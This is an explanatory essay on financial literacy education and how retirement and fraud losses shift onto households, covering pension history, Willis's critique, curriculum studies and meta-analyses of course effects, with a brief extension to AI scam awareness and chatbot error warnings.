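# Financial Literacy, AI Literacy and the Shifting of Risk onto Individuals

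## Financial literacy, AI literacy and the movement of risk onto households

Financial literacy education teaches people how to make their own decisions about saving, borrowing, insurance and investment. Governments, schools, employers and banks have promoted it since the 1990s. Over much the same period, American employers replaced guaranteed pensions with accounts in which workers manage their own investments. Critical financial literacy is an approach that teaches and studies money decisions together with the institutions, laws and inequalities that shape them. Researchers in this field argue that financial literacy education moves losses onto households when a government offers it in place of regulation. Similar teaching about artificial intelligence has since appeared. Banks and public agencies tell people how to recognise AI scams, and the companies that make chatbots tell users to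 check the answers.

An invented case illustrates the disagreement. Ruth, a 71-year-old retired school secretary, gets a call from her daughter's number and hears what sounds like her daughter, crying. The caller says she has hit a cyclist and needs $9,400 for a lawyer within the hour. A man then comes on the line and reads out account details, and Ruth sends the money from her banking app. Her daughter was at work the whole time. Somebody had used an AI service to clone her voice from a few seconds of a video she had posted.

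One explanation of the fraud is that Ruth failed to check. She did not hang up and ring her daughter back, the two had never agreed a family password, and she tapped past a scam warning her bank showed her before the payment. The fraud can also be explained by what the companies involved allowed. The voice-cloning platform let a stranger upload another person's voice without proof of consent. The phone network delivered the call under a number the caller had no right to use. Ruth's bank released a payment ten times larger than any she had made that year, to someone she had never paid before. The receiving bank had opened the account nine days earlier and let the money leave within twenty minutes.

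Both accounts are true. The one about Ruth's failure to check is an example of competence framing, which means attributing a harm to what the harmed person did not know or check. One call back would have saved her $9,400. But this account suggests individual-level measures such as leaflets, workshops and clearer warnings, which try to change what people do within the existing rules. The account about the platform, the network and the banks suggests system-level measures such as a consent check for cloned voices or a day's delay on unusual payments, which change the rules, products or incentives.

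### Pensions and the risk shift

The US government defines financial literacy as the "skills, knowledge, and tools that equip people to make individual financial decisions" (quoted in *Financial Literacy and Financial Education*, Cooper's 2021 report for Congress). Researchers usually measure it with three questions. Would $100 in a savings account at 2 percent interest grow to more than $102 after five years? If the account pays 1 percent while prices rise by 2 percent, will the money buy more or less after a year? Is the stock of a single company usually safer than a stock mutual fund? In a 2019 Federal Reserve survey, 35 percent of respondents answered all three correctly.

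In 1980 far fewer workers needed to know the answer to the question about stocks, because they had defined-benefit plans, in which the employer chose the investments and bore the risk. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *67 percent of private industry workers had access to retirement plans* (2021) explains that the employer in such a plan promises a retirement income based on a formula that uses salary, years of service and age. In a defined-contribution plan, such as the American 401(k), the worker and often the employer pay into an individual account, and the worker retires on whatever the contributions and returns have produced.

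This example, again with invented numbers, shows who bears the loss when markets fall. A worker retires with a final salary of $60,000 after thirty years in a plan that pays 1.5 percent of that salary for each year of service. The pension is 0.015 × 30 × $60,000, or $27,000 a year. Suppose insurers sell $5 of yearly lifetime income for every $100, so the employer needs $540,000 in its fund to cover this pension. A colleague with the same salary and career instead has $540,000 in a 401(k) account, which would buy the same $27,000 a year. Just before both retire, the investments in both the fund and the account lose 30 percent. The last column shows the results of a 30 percent gain.

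| | No change | 30 percent fall | 30 percent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments behind each pension | $540,000 | $378,000 | $702,000 |
| Yearly income, defined-benefit plan | $27,000 | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| Yearly income, defined-contribution account | $27,000 | $18,900 | $35,100 |

The worker with the account loses $8,100 a year for life, or $675 a month. The worker with the pension loses nothing, and the employer must make up a $162,000 shortfall. The Department of Labor's *Private Pension Plan Bulletin* (2026) lists this duty, along with higher cost, among the burdens of defined-benefit plans for employers. If investments rise instead, the account holder keeps the whole gain.

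A worker here who understood the danger through financial education could have sold shares in the years before retirement, which would have reduced the loss but also slowed expected growth. Education would not have given the worker a way to make the employer pay for the rest of the loss.

Some workers also lost out under the older arrangement. Brookings (2016) notes that workers who change employers forfeit some pension income. Under the formula above, someone who left after fifteen years on a salary of $40,000 would get 0.015 × 15 × $40,000, or $9,000 a year. The same fifteen years counted at the final salary of $60,000 would have brought $13,500. The Scholars Strategy Network adds that inflation can erode a fixed pension, and that workers can receive less than they were promised if the sponsoring firm fails. Federal insurance backs defined-benefit plans, so workers usually still receive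 some pension after a sponsor fails.

In 1980, 38 percent of private-sector workers had a defined-benefit plan (a guaranteed pension) and 18 percent had a defined-contribution plan (an account), including 10 percent who had both, according to *Retirement plans are changing*, a table by the Labor Department's pension agency. In March 2026, 9 percent of private industry workers participated in a defined-benefit plan and 49 percent in a defined-contribution plan, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Benefits in the United States* (2026). These figures come from different sources, so the exact size of the fall in defined-benefit coverage is uncertain. The Employee Benefit Research Institute, a nonprofit, tried to extend the older series on a consistent basis. Its *Only 11 Percent of US Private-Sector Wage and Salary Workers Participate* (2019) reports that defined-benefit participation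 fell from 38 percent in 1979 to 11 percent in 2017.

The Department of Labor's *Private Pension Plan Bulletin Historical Tables and Graphs 1975-2022* (2024) lists 30.1 million active participants in private defined-benefit plans in 1980 and 18.9 million in defined-contribution plans. For 2023, the department counted 11.1 million in defined-benefit plans and 96.4 million in defined-contribution plans, though the second figure includes people who could contribute to a 401(k) but did not. In state and local government, 75 percent of workers were still in a defined-benefit plan in 2026.

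Even in 1980, only 38 percent of private-sector workers had a guaranteed pension. By 1997 that share had fallen to 21 percent, while the share with a plan of any kind was 46 percent in both years. The plans workers had increasingly left the investment risk with them.

The political scientist Jacob Hacker named this change, and others like it, in his 2006 book *The Great Risk Shift*. In *Restoring Retirement Security*, testimony to a House committee during the market crash of autumn 2008, Hacker (2008) described "a massive transfer of economic risk from broad structures of insurance" to American families. Retirement was the clearest case, because a 401(k) leaves the worker with several risks. The market may fall, the worker may outlive the money, and a worker who changes jobs may spend the savings early. Hacker told the committee that more than 80 percent of large and medium-sized firms had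 offered a defined-benefit plan twenty-five years earlier. That figure is consistent with Dickerson (2003). *Employee Participation in Defined Benefit and Defined Contribution Plans, 1985-2000* reports that participation in defined-benefit plans among full-time staff at medium and large private establishments fell from 80 percent in 1985 to 36 percent in 2000.

The thesis extends beyond pensions. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), Hacker reported that the share of workers with health insurance from their own employer fell from 66 to 54 percent between 1979 and 1998. He also reported that among families whose income dropped over a two-year period, the median drop grew from about 25 percent in the 1970s to about 40 percent. The income figures come from one long-running survey, and Hacker attributes them to unstable jobs and changes in the family as well as to shrinking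 insurance coverage. The pension figures are firmer, and they show a loss moving from one identifiable party to another.

Risk could shift onto households without anyone intending it. Hacker notes that Congress added section 401(k) to the tax code in 1978 to settle disputes over profit-sharing plans, and that a congressional report described the expected effects as "negligible". In the testimony, Hacker proposes keeping the accounts but making them universal, with a low-cost default fund and automatic conversion into a lifetime income at retirement, and warns that encouraging workers to make "more or smarter investments" would not be enough.

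### How financial literacy became public policy

The Department of Labor launched a Retirement Savings Education Campaign in July 1995. By the department's counts, defined-contribution plans had 42.2 million active participants that year and defined-benefit plans had 23.4 million. In June 1996 it addressed a legal obstacle to this kind of education. Under the federal pension law of 1974, a person who gives workers investment advice for a fee can become a fiduciary, who is personally liable for losses caused by a breach of duty. Many employers had therefore taught their staff little or nothing about investing, for fear that a seminar would count as advice.

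The Department of Labor's *Interpretive Bulletin 96-1; Participant Investment Education* (1996) listed four kinds of material that would not count as investment advice: information about the plan, general financial information, model portfolios, and interactive tools that workers could use to design their own. According to the department's press notice, *Labor Department Finalizes Guidance On Investment Education* (1996), employers could supply this material without liability for losses from workers' investment decisions. "Everyone wins with this program," said Robert Reich, the Secretary of Labor.

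In the bulletin, the department openly acknowledged the shift in risk, writing that more employees were directing their own investments and "thereby, assuming more responsibility for ensuring the adequacy of their retirement income". The bulletin did not cause that shift, since workers already bore the investment risk, and it probably brought them information that nervous employers would have withheld. It also distinguished education from advice. An employer who educates workers is not liable when their choices turn out badly, while an adviser may be.

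One piece of the recommended teaching shows how it can be misleading to blame financial decisions on a lack of competence. The department urged educators to tell workers who change jobs to leave their retirement savings alone or move them straight into another retirement account. Most people who received their savings as a lump sum did not do so, despite taxes and a 10 percent penalty for younger workers. Research cited in Hacker's testimony points to a reason other than ignorance. Workers who had been laid off were 47 percent less likely to keep the money invested, and those who left to care for a relative were 77 percent less likely. Many of them seem to have spent the savings to replace lost wages, a need that a lesson on tax penalties does not meet.

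The next year, Congress wrote savings education into law with the *Savings Are Vital to Everyone's Retirement Act of 1997* (1997). Congress found that a "leading obstacle" to saving for retirement was that too many Americans were unaware of the available benefits or lacked "the knowledge and resources" to use them. A lack of resources could be a cause separate from ignorance, but the Act's remedies were a public education programme, a website and a series of national summits. The Act kept Social Security, the public pension that pools risk across almost the whole workforce, off the summits' agenda.

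Financial literacy came into schools through industry. The American Prospect (2019), drawing on the journalist Helaine Olen's book *Pound Foolish*, traces the movement to the mid-1990s, when car lenders were selling high-interest loans to risky borrowers and bankruptcies were rising. William Odom, then chief executive of Ford Motor Credit, wanted to teach people to handle credit better, and he helped launch the Jump$tart Coalition, a nonprofit that promotes personal finance teaching in American schools. Education Week (2000) reported that the coalition's partners included the Federal Trade Commission, Visa and the Mortgage Bankers Association, and that credit card companies had paid for some of the curricula it listed. Critics see such sponsorship as an excuse for lenders to shed responsibility, a charge that Columbia Journalism Review has repeated.

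National strategies for financial education followed. In 2003 Congress created the Financial Literacy and Education Commission, which now includes the heads of 22 federal agencies and a White House council. In June 2005 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its first recommendation on the subject, the *Recommendation on Principles and Good Practices for Financial Education and Awareness*. Its background note gives households' growing responsibility as one reason. Elsewhere, in a passage that Investment Executive quotes, the OECD wrote more bluntly that defined-contribution schemes "transfer longevity and investment risks to households" and that better education was therefore "essential".

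President George W. Bush set up an advisory council on financial literacy in early 2008. After the financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, giving it rules to enforce and making education one of its core functions. By 2019, nineteen states required financial education for high school graduation, up from thirteen in 2011. When the OECD (2020) revised its recommendation, it placed education "within a robust financial consumer protection framework". Defenders of education can fairly cite that clause against anyone who says they want education to replace rules, but the clause doesn't show whether governments have used education that way.

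### AI literacy and the question of who bears the loss

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills to use AI systems, judge their output and recognise their misuse. It reaches ordinary users through two kinds of message. Scam-awareness messages teach people to hang up on an urgent call and ring back on a number they already have, to agree a family password, and to distrust any request for secrecy. Messages about checking AI output are usually a short line near the text box warning that the system can make mistakes and asking the user to verify anything important. These mistakes are model errors, meaning false or harmful outputs, including invented facts and sources.

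A bank that warns Ruth about cloned voices may be able to stop her payment, but it did not build the cloning service. A company that prints a warning about errors under its own chatbot, by contrast, made the product and can change it.

Neither message is in itself a risk shift. A risk shift is a change in rules, contracts or products that moves a possible loss from an institution to an individual, such as replacing a defined-benefit plan with a 401(k). If the law already left Ruth to bear her $9,400 loss, a leaflet about cloned voices does not change that. Her position does change if her bank's contract, or a court, treats the warning she tapped past as a reason to refuse her a refund.

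Critics of financial education often combine three claims, which Ruth's case helps separate. The first is that education does too little. This would be true if Ruth had attended a scam workshop in March and still sent the money in June because the voice on the phone sounded like her daughter's. The second is that education moves losses onto individuals. This would be true if the workshop or the warning on her screen counted against her when she asked for the money back, which could happen even if workshops cut fraud by half. The third is that education draws attention away from causes that institutions control. This would be true if her neighbours heard only that she had failed to check and stopped asking why the second bank had let the money go in twenty minutes. Each claim needs its own evidence, and consumer finance has several decades of it. How far does each claim hold in consumer finance,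 and how much of what holds also applies to people now told to spot AI scams or check an AI's answers?

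## The argument that financial education blames individuals

All three claims appear in *Against Financial Literacy Education* (Willis, 2008), a law review article by Lauren Willis, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles who specialises in the regulation of financial products. In 2007 the US Senate had declared April to be Financial Literacy Month, and President Bush had called for financial education in an August speech about mortgage foreclosures. Willis urged governments to give up the search for teaching that works and to look for better policies.

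American law at the time mostly let firms sell whatever loans, insurance and investments they liked, as long as they disclosed the terms. As products grew more complicated, fewer buyers could understand the disclosures, and policymakers turned to education to help them. Willis calls this arrangement "regulation through education" and notes that it appealed to people who agreed on little else. Liberals pictured confident consumers, free-marketers pictured abundant choice, and conservatives pictured a buyer who understands her decisions and "therefore can be held accountable for them".

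The arrangement works only if a course improves ordinary people's decisions enough for them to protect themselves against the products that firms actually sell. Willis gives several reasons to think that no course will do so.

### Why Willis expects teaching to fall short

Financial products change faster than the lessons about them. Americans long relied on the rule of spending no more than 28 percent of monthly income on a mortgage. Willis (2011) points out in *The Financial Education Fallacy* that the rule was easy to apply while payments stayed level. Suppose a hypothetical couple earns $5,000 a month and borrows $230,000 over thirty years, at 4 percent for the first two years and a variable rate after that. Their payment starts at $1,098, or 22 percent of income, which is well within the rule. If the rate then rises to 9 percent, the payment becomes $1,810, or 36 percent, so the rule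 has misled them even though they applied it correctly.

A better teacher would have told them to check whether they could afford the highest payment the contract allowed. But people would have to learn something different for the next product. Willis mentions option mortgages, which let borrowers choose how much to pay each month, and then medical credit cards. People also buy homes and choose pensions too rarely to learn from experience. Many struggle with basic arithmetic as well. In a survey of Americans near retirement that Willis cites, more than 40 percent could not divide lottery winnings among five people.

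Sellers have far more money than teachers. Willis told an interviewer in Money Magazine's *Why you can't teach money* (2008) that sellers spend billions. They also adapt, as when public campaigns warned borrowers about predatory mortgages and lenders of every kind rewrote their advertising to stress how trustworthy they were.

Financial knowledge also does not remove the habits of mind that sellers exploit. Choosing a mortgage is stressful, and the results may take years to show. People who know the material still put the decision off, assume that illness or job loss will happen to somebody else, or trust a friendly salesperson. Attempts to train people out of such habits have had narrow results. For instance, immediate feedback over repeated games reduced overconfidence, but only about decisions that had the same form as the game.

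Willis also argues that some students finish a course more confident but no more skilled, and make worse decisions as a result. Her evidence for this is thinner. In one survey, over 16 percent of people who gave their own financial literacy the top rating scored in the bottom quarter on a test. That shows overconfidence is common, but not that courses cause it, and Willis writes only that education "appears" to have this effect on some consumers. The economist Dunn, who accepts most of her case, notes that the researchers Allgood and Walstad reached the opposite view, that confidence improves results even without competence.

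The last of these reasons is time. When credit card issuers offered a free online course to thousands of customers at risk of falling behind, 0.4 percent tried to log on and 0.03 percent finished. Willis concludes that education would have to be compulsory and continue through adult life to reach everyone. She considers this more intrusive than regulating how firms reward their salespeople.

In *Financial Literacy Education Under Attack* (Credit Slips, 2008), an educator who provides such courses replied that Willis gives up on people too soon. The educator agreed that paper disclosures and badly designed courses fail, but argued that teaching can change how people think, and so how they behave, if it lasts long enough and suits its audience. Cognitive therapy, the educator noted, relies on the same process. The educator also argued that complexity strengthens the case for teaching, since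 people with no grounding in finance cannot tell a good adviser from a bad one, and that parents can pass knowledge on to their children, whereas consumer protection laws "come and go like the wind".

That last point is hard to dismiss, because a borrower needs to know what interest is whether the rules are strict or lax. It is a weaker reply to the objection that products change, because parents passed on the 28 percent rule too.

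Willis answered in the comments with a story about her brother, who lives on a small fixed income. He knew that overdrawing his account by $1 would cost him $35, and he kept a notebook of his spending. One month he forgot an entry, misremembered a cost or switched two digits, and was charged the fee for overdrawing by about $7. She wrote that teaching him more about budgeting would not help and would be "insulting to his intelligence". She wanted banks to block overdrafts unless a customer asked for them.

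Her brother's case complicates the charge that critics underrate people's agency. He used his judgement about as well as anyone could, but the product left no room for error. Willis adds that many people, left to themselves, prefer not to choose. They follow a relative's advice or keep what they have, and she thinks rules should support that preference.

### Shame, and the rules nobody writes

The rest of the argument is political. If a government protects consumers only by teaching them, those who get into trouble seem to have wasted the protection. Willis argues that this approach blames and shames people for their plight and deflects calls for effective rules. She does not explain how shame leads to fewer rules, but presumably people who are ashamed of a debt complain less about the lender. She wrote on Credit Slips that as long as overdraft fees remain lucrative, banks will say that education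 is enough for people like her brother, and Congress will not force the banks to change.

Many educators see no conflict between regulation and education. The blog Policycents (2008) replied that the two are "complements, not substitutes" and that policymakers already pursue both. The Credit Slips educator thought regulation would be far better for society if it could have only one, but added that "we can have both".

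Both sides soon had events to cite. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau combined rules and teaching in one agency. The American Prospect reports that a year after Congress created the agency, the Senate held a hearing titled "Financial Literacy: Empowering Americans to Prevent the Next Financial Crisis". The hearing shows that senators still described a banking crisis as something educated households could prevent, but not that Congress would have written stricter rules if nobody had taught budgeting.

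### What would refute each claim

Willis's reasons support separate conclusions, and evidence against one may have no bearing on the others.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Education does too little | Trials in which people assigned to a course at random later have far fewer fees, debts or losses, at a reasonable cost | Higher test scores, or a gain that leaves most of the harm in place |
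| Education moves losses onto individuals | Contracts, refund rules and court rulings that treat taught and untaught customers alike, and losses that fall on the same party before and after the teaching | Proof that the course works |
| Education draws attention away from causes that institutions control | Taught people who support regulation as much as untaught people do, and legislatures that write as many rules after funding courses as before | Proof that the course works, or that its teachers mean well |

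The claim that education does too little depends on what counts as enough. *Evidence and Ideology in Assessing the Effectiveness of Financial Literacy*, a companion article by Willis, criticised the studies that policymakers cited as proof that courses work. But a sound study that found a small benefit would refute only the idea that education does nothing. Willis's standard is whether people can protect themselves with what they learn, and a defender may reasonably call that too high, because education can be worthwhile even if it doesn't protect everyone who receives it.

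Willis's account of how losses moved to individuals follows a different order from the one her followers sometimes suggest. In her account, employers replaced pensions with individual accounts, and lenders stopped asking for proof of income, which left borrowers to work out what they could afford. Education then followed as a "corollary". The history of the 401(k) fits this sequence, since workers already bore the investment risk when the Department of Labor began its campaign in 1995, so the courses did not cause that shift. Institutions may still hold people to their losses more readily once someone has taught or warned them, as Willis's remark about accountability suggests. Evidence for this would have to come from refund decisions and court cases, which her article's opening argument does not include.

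A financial education course can work and still leave people worse off if it draws lawmakers' attention away from the fees themselves. In a hypothetical example, a bank has 10,000 customers who each pay four $35 overdraft fees a year, or $1.4 million in all. A course cuts the fees they pay by a tenth, saving them $140,000 a year. Impressed, the state legislature drops a bill that would have halved the fees and saved customers $700,000 a year. Customers are then $560,000 a year worse off than they would have been under the bill alone.

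Suppose instead that there was never a bill, but the bank stops refunding the first fee of the year on request for customers who have taken the course. Those customers now pay the $35 that the bank used to refund, so a loss has shifted to them even though the course had no effect on politics. If the course had not changed anyone's fees, and nobody had changed a rule or a refund because of it, only the claim that education does too little would be true.

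### What the courses contain

Critics who say that education hides causes usually start from the teaching materials. In *Good Intentions*, McHattie (2022) examined Each One Teach One, a Canadian programme. Vancity, a credit union (a financial cooperative owned by its members), started it in 2008 and later shared it through the national credit union association. More than 95 credit unions now send trained staff to give free workshops from its 17 modules, which range from basic banking to fraud prevention. The programme forbids them to sell anything.

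McHattie, one of those trainers, read the guides to all 17 modules and counted passages that matched eight themes. The themes came from a 2017 study in which Levon Blue and Laura Pinto analysed nine modules from Prosper Canada, a non-profit that TD Bank co-founded.

| Theme | Passages in the credit union guides |
|---|---|
| Participants lack knowledge | 77 |
| Participants have a choice | 52 |
| Participants need to make effective decisions | 29 |
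| Beliefs about money | 18 |
| Negative assumptions about participants | 9 |
| Setting financial goals | 8 |
| Assumptions about socio-economic status | 5 |
| Needing skills in order to budget | 4 |

The largest number, McHattie's 77 passages, is the least informative because it includes plain definitions, such as what a financial institution is, and any introductory course would score highly on that measure. Some individual passages are better evidence. One guide tells participants that their credit will improve if they make good decisions and show patience and discipline, without mentioning illness or recession. A module on borrowing classes payday loans as bad and bank loans as good, but it doesn't tell people who need money today and may not qualify for a bank loan where else to go.

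McHattie also counted 70 positive passages, in which trainers invite different opinions or send people to professional advice without judgement. Blue and Pinto found that Prosper Canada's examples portrayed people on low incomes as financially illiterate, but McHattie found no such examples in the credit union guides, so courses evidently differ in how much blame they imply. McHattie still concludes that the programme, although well intended, may reinforce inequality because it presents financial health as within the participant's control.

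Analysing the text cannot establish what participants take away, as McHattie acknowledges, because it leaves out their ability to question or resist what they hear. The programme's own information does not establish this either, since its evaluation form asks whether the session was interesting and useful, and Vancity reports that more than 20,000 people have attended.

American school materials have drawn similar criticism. In Rethinking Schools' *You're to Blame*, a high school teacher reviewed several, including a curriculum from the Minnesota Council on Economic Education and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Its unit on earning income explains wages by workers' skills and education and has no lesson on unions. In its unit on borrowing, students play lenders, and the unit does not cover compound interest or adjustable rates. Leaving out adjustable rates is a fault even if the only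 aim is to teach money skills, as the case of the couple with the $1,810 payment illustrates. The teacher also noticed that a TD Bank curriculum warns students about thieves who search their rubbish for personal details, but not about employers who withhold wages.

The writer is a campaigner who chose striking examples, and a representative sample of curricula might look milder. Still, 37 states had legislation on financial literacy in schools by autumn 2022, so the lessons' omissions affect many students.

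There is less evidence about the people in the classroom. Thomas Lucey compared trainee teachers before and after instruction in how to teach personal finance. Some who received the conventional version moved away from the view that social studies should prepare students to take part in civic life, and towards the view that it should produce responsible people who pay their bills on time and invest well. Some who received a version that connected money to wider economic questions moved towards teaching students to seek justice. Willis (2017), in *Finance-Informed Citizens, Citizen-Informed Finance*, treats these results as revealing. They bear on the claim about hidden causes, because the two versions moved attitudes in different directions. But Lucey measured views about a teacher's job, and a person can want pupils to pay bills on time and also want a cap on overdraft fees. Testing whether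 instruction changes support for regulation would take an experiment that measures that support directly.

### Who pays for the teaching

Banks, insurers and card companies fund or supply much of the material used in financial education. Willis found industry involved in some part of financial education in virtually every country described in a 2016 international handbook, including Italy, Singapore, South Africa and Zambia. In German public schools, bank staff and self-employed investment advisers teach classes. Dunn lists Visa, Bank of America and Fidelity among the firms with representatives on the board of the Jump$tart Coalition. According to The American Prospect, financial firms sponsor training and school curricula while lobbying hard against regulation of their own business.

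Willis was puzzled that financial firms sponsor financial education. Customers who manage their money well are usually less profitable, so effective courses should reduce their sponsors' profits. Some firms use the courses as marketing. Others pay for courses whose content they do not control, and Willis infers that they fear stricter rules if they cannot point to education as the solution.

The inference is plausible, but it fits some firms better than others. William Odom of Ford Motor Credit helped to launch Jump$tart while defaults on car loans were cutting into profits, and a lender that loses money on defaults has good reason to want borrowers who can budget. A bank that earns $35 from each overdraft has much less reason to want careful customers. Testimony at hearings or lobbying papers in which a firm cites its courses as a reason to reject a specific rule would be stronger evidence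 than a list of sponsors.

The Credit Slips educator was willing to take creditors' money. Creditors may support education in the hope that it will serve as a placebo for law reform, the educator wrote, but that hope does not make it one. On this view, educators should guard their control of the content. That answers the worry about biased lessons but not Willis's other worry, because a firm arguing against a rule can point to an excellent, independent course as easily as to a poor one.

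### Whether to reform financial education or drop it

Critics who largely agree about what is wrong disagree about what schools should do. In *Consumers or Critical Citizens?* (2012), Chris Arthur, a Toronto teacher and researcher, wants schools to keep teaching financial literacy but change its purpose. Arthur contrasts a consumer, who chooses wisely among the options on offer, with a critical citizen, who also acts with others to change the options. Ontario's 2011 guide to financial literacy has students consider the effects of "their own choices as consumers". A 1987 consumer education curriculum from Saskatchewan went further, describing political action citizens could take on matters an individual shopper can hardly influence.

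Arthur's comparison shows that curriculum writers choose to teach from the consumer's point of view. Students still learn to calculate interest in Arthur's version. The Ontario guide does mention world economic forces, as Arthur acknowledges, but only as something for consumers to understand. Arthur also makes a broader Marxist case against capitalism, but a reader can accept the point about curricula without it.

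Willis herself moved towards this position. In 2008 she wanted to replace the search for effective education with a search for better policies. In 2017 she still thought that society should probably abandon the idea of "financial literacy", but she wanted schools to produce "finance-informed citizens" who could help to decide how finance works. She proposed exercises that teach money skills and politics together, such as acting out the purchase of a car on credit. A buyer who bargains the price down from $20,000 to $19,000 lowers the monthly payment only from $387 to $385 if the dealer raises the rate on a five-year loan from 6 to 8 percent. Willis concedes that students may not follow the algebra, but they will probably learn that sellers set these prices, that some charge vulnerable buyers more, and that the law limits this in some ways and permits it in others.

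In the 1930s Ella Baker, later a leader of the American civil rights movement, taught consumer education to Black workers in a New Deal programme. Her syllabus included the question "Why so much poverty in so rich a country as America?" Agata Soroko presents her as a model in *The Politics of Teaching Financial Literacy Education* (2021), a study of ten secondary teachers in Ontario and Québec based on interviews, focus groups and lesson plans. All ten said they took a critical approach. Some nonetheless kept to the mainstream idea of the subject, while others reworked it to deal with economic justice, and teachers moved between approaches to suit their aims. Soroko sought out unusual teachers, so the study does not show how common such lessons are. It does suggest that a critical curriculum would need more than sympathetic staff, since even some of these teachers taught the standard version.

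Dunn sees little point in the effort. The obstacles Willis describes are mostly practical, such as time, money and the speed of change, but Dunn argues that adequate financial literacy is impossible in principle, because much of what a household would need to know is unknowable. Pensions are the clearest case. A hypothetical worker retires at 67 with $300,000, in a country where people of that age live to 82 on average. Ignoring interest, that is $20,000 a year for fifteen years. If the worker dies at 70, $240,000 is left unspent. If the worker lives to 90, the last eight years have no income from savings. Spreading the money out to 90 would cut it to about $13,000 a year. The worker cannot learn from any course how long they will live. A pension fund with thousands of members can pay each of them close to $20,000 a year for life, because it can use the money left by members who die early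 to pay those who live longer.

Dunn extends the point to investments, whose future value depends on what other people will think they are worth. Central bankers and fund managers misjudge that value, and a course that taught most people to do better than average would be logically absurd.

The pension example is sound, but it is a stronger argument for pooling risk than against financial education. A worker who understands the problem could use the savings to buy an annuity, an insurance product that pays an income for life, if one is available at a fair price. Dunn replies that the gains from such knowledge are too small to justify the effort. Whether that is true depends on the size of the gains and of the effort, which cannot be determined by arguing that the future is unknowable.

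Willis had already objected to a similar thesis from Bernd Remmele, a contributor to the 2016 handbook, who called finance incomprehensible. She argued that describing markets this way makes them look like forces of nature that people did not build and cannot change. Dunn also rejects the idea that markets cannot be changed, and holds that only social and political change can deal with the inequalities behind poor financial outcomes. But Dunn expects little help from lessons in personal finance, while Willis thinks citizens need some financial education to demand that change.

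McHattie raises a practical difficulty for the reformers. Someone considering bankruptcy comes to a ninety-minute workshop. An account of how the financial system produces debt might be accurate, but a list of the options and the steps to take would probably help them more.

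## How much financial education changes what people do

Willis predicted that courses would change people's decisions too little to protect them, but few sound experiments existed when she wrote. In *Evidence and Ideology in Assessing the Effectiveness of Financial Literacy Education* (2009), she criticised the available studies for relying on self-reports and often lacking a proper comparison group. Researchers have since run dozens of randomised experiments, which offer a course to people chosen by chance, and two teams have averaged the results in meta-analyses. Sceptics tend to cite one meta-analysis and defenders the other, but the two averages are closer than they appear from the papers' summaries.

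### The two meta-analyses

*Financial Literacy, Financial Education and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2013) covers 201 studies from 168 papers. In 90 of the studies, people received financial education through a school course, workshop, counselling or newsletter, and researchers then looked at what they did with their money. In the other 111, there was no teaching, and researchers compared people's scores on a test of financial knowledge with how they saved, borrowed or invested.

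Teaching explained about 0.1 percent of the variance in behaviour, a measure of how much people differ from one another, while test scores explained about 1.8 percent. Advocates of education often cite the test scores, since people who know more do manage money better on average. Those people may differ in other ways too, so Fernandes and colleagues ran two surveys of about 500 American adults each, covering five behaviours such as keeping an emergency fund and paying credit card bills on time. Knowledge predicted all five when the researchers controlled only for background characteristics. When they also controlled for skill with numbers, the habit of planning, confidence in looking for financial information and willingness to take investment risks, knowledge predicted one behaviour in the first survey and two in the second. The surveys do not prove knowledge useless, since it might itself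 turn people into planners, as the researchers acknowledge. But they suggest that a course which raises test scores will change behaviour by less than the test-score studies imply.

In *Financial Education Affects Financial Knowledge and Downstream Behaviors*, Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2020) reviewed 76 experiments, all randomised, with more than 160,000 participants in 33 countries. The programmes ranged from a brochure to more than 100 hours of instruction. The typical programme involved seven hours of teaching, with a follow-up about six months later. The average course raised scores on knowledge tests by 0.20 standard deviations and improved financial behaviour by 0.10. The researchers described these effects as at least three times as large as the average in earlier work.

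### From variance to people out of a hundred

A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people are spread around the average. About two thirds of people usually lie within one SD of it. An effect of 0.10 SD means that people offered a course moved, on average, a tenth of that distance.

Converting the 0.1 percent figure to the same unit, standard deviations, takes two steps. The figure is roughly the square of a correlation, which Fernandes and colleagues report as 0.032 on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Doubling a small correlation gives the difference between a taught and an untaught group, here 0.064 standard deviations.

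If 50 out of 100 people would build up an emergency fund without a course, and people's inclination to save follows a bell curve, then a course that moves everyone 0.064 SD towards saving would lead about 2.5 more of them to build one. A course with an effect of 0.10 SD would lead four more to do so. The table applies the same conversion to the main estimates.

| Estimate of the effect on behaviour | Effect size (SD) | People out of 100 who act, if 50 would have acted anyway |
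|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues, all 90 teaching studies | 0.064 | 52.5 |
| Fernandes and colleagues, 15 randomised estimates only | 0.018 | 50.7 |
| Kaiser and colleagues, assuming every course has the same true effect | 0.065 | 52.6 |
| Kaiser and colleagues, allowing true effects to differ | 0.100 | 54.0 |
| Kaiser and colleagues, corrected for publication bias | 0.057 | 52.3 |

Some researchers instead apply the effect size directly to the yes-or-no outcome, which gives slightly larger gains of 3.2 people for 0.064 SD and 5 people for 0.10 SD.

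The phrase "three times as large" compares 0.065 with 0.018, the result from the 15 randomised estimates in the earlier paper. The well-known 0.1 percent comes from all 90 teaching studies. Measured against that figure, Kaiser and colleagues' preferred estimate of 0.10 SD is only about one and a half times as large.

Kaiser and colleagues also object to reporting variance at all, because squaring a correlation makes useful effects look negligible. In their example from schools in developing countries, better-structured teaching typically raises test scores by 0.13 SD. This gain explains only 0.36 percent of the variance in scores, yet other researchers equate it to 0.6 to 0.9 years of ordinary schooling. The objection is fair, because a reader who sees "0.1 percent" may well imagine one person in a thousand changing, when the real number is 25, though that is still a small change in behaviour.

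### Why the estimates differ

The two estimates differ mainly because Kaiser and colleagues had more than five times as many randomised experiments. Fernandes and colleagues had 13 papers with such experiments, because few others existed. Adding the newer experiments and analysing them in much the same way raised the average effect from 0.018 to 0.065 SD.

The rest of the rise, from 0.065 to 0.10, comes from how the researchers weighted the experiments. In an invented example, a study with 500 participants finds an effect of 0.20 SD and one with 10,000 finds 0.02 SD. If both courses have the same true effect, the small study is a noisier measurement of it, so the large study should count twenty times as much, and the average is about 0.03 SD. If the true effects differ, say because one course was an intensive class and the other a leaflet, each study is evidence about a different kind of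 course. Assuming that true effects vary between courses by around 0.1 SD, the large study counts less than twice as much and the average rises to almost 0.09 SD.

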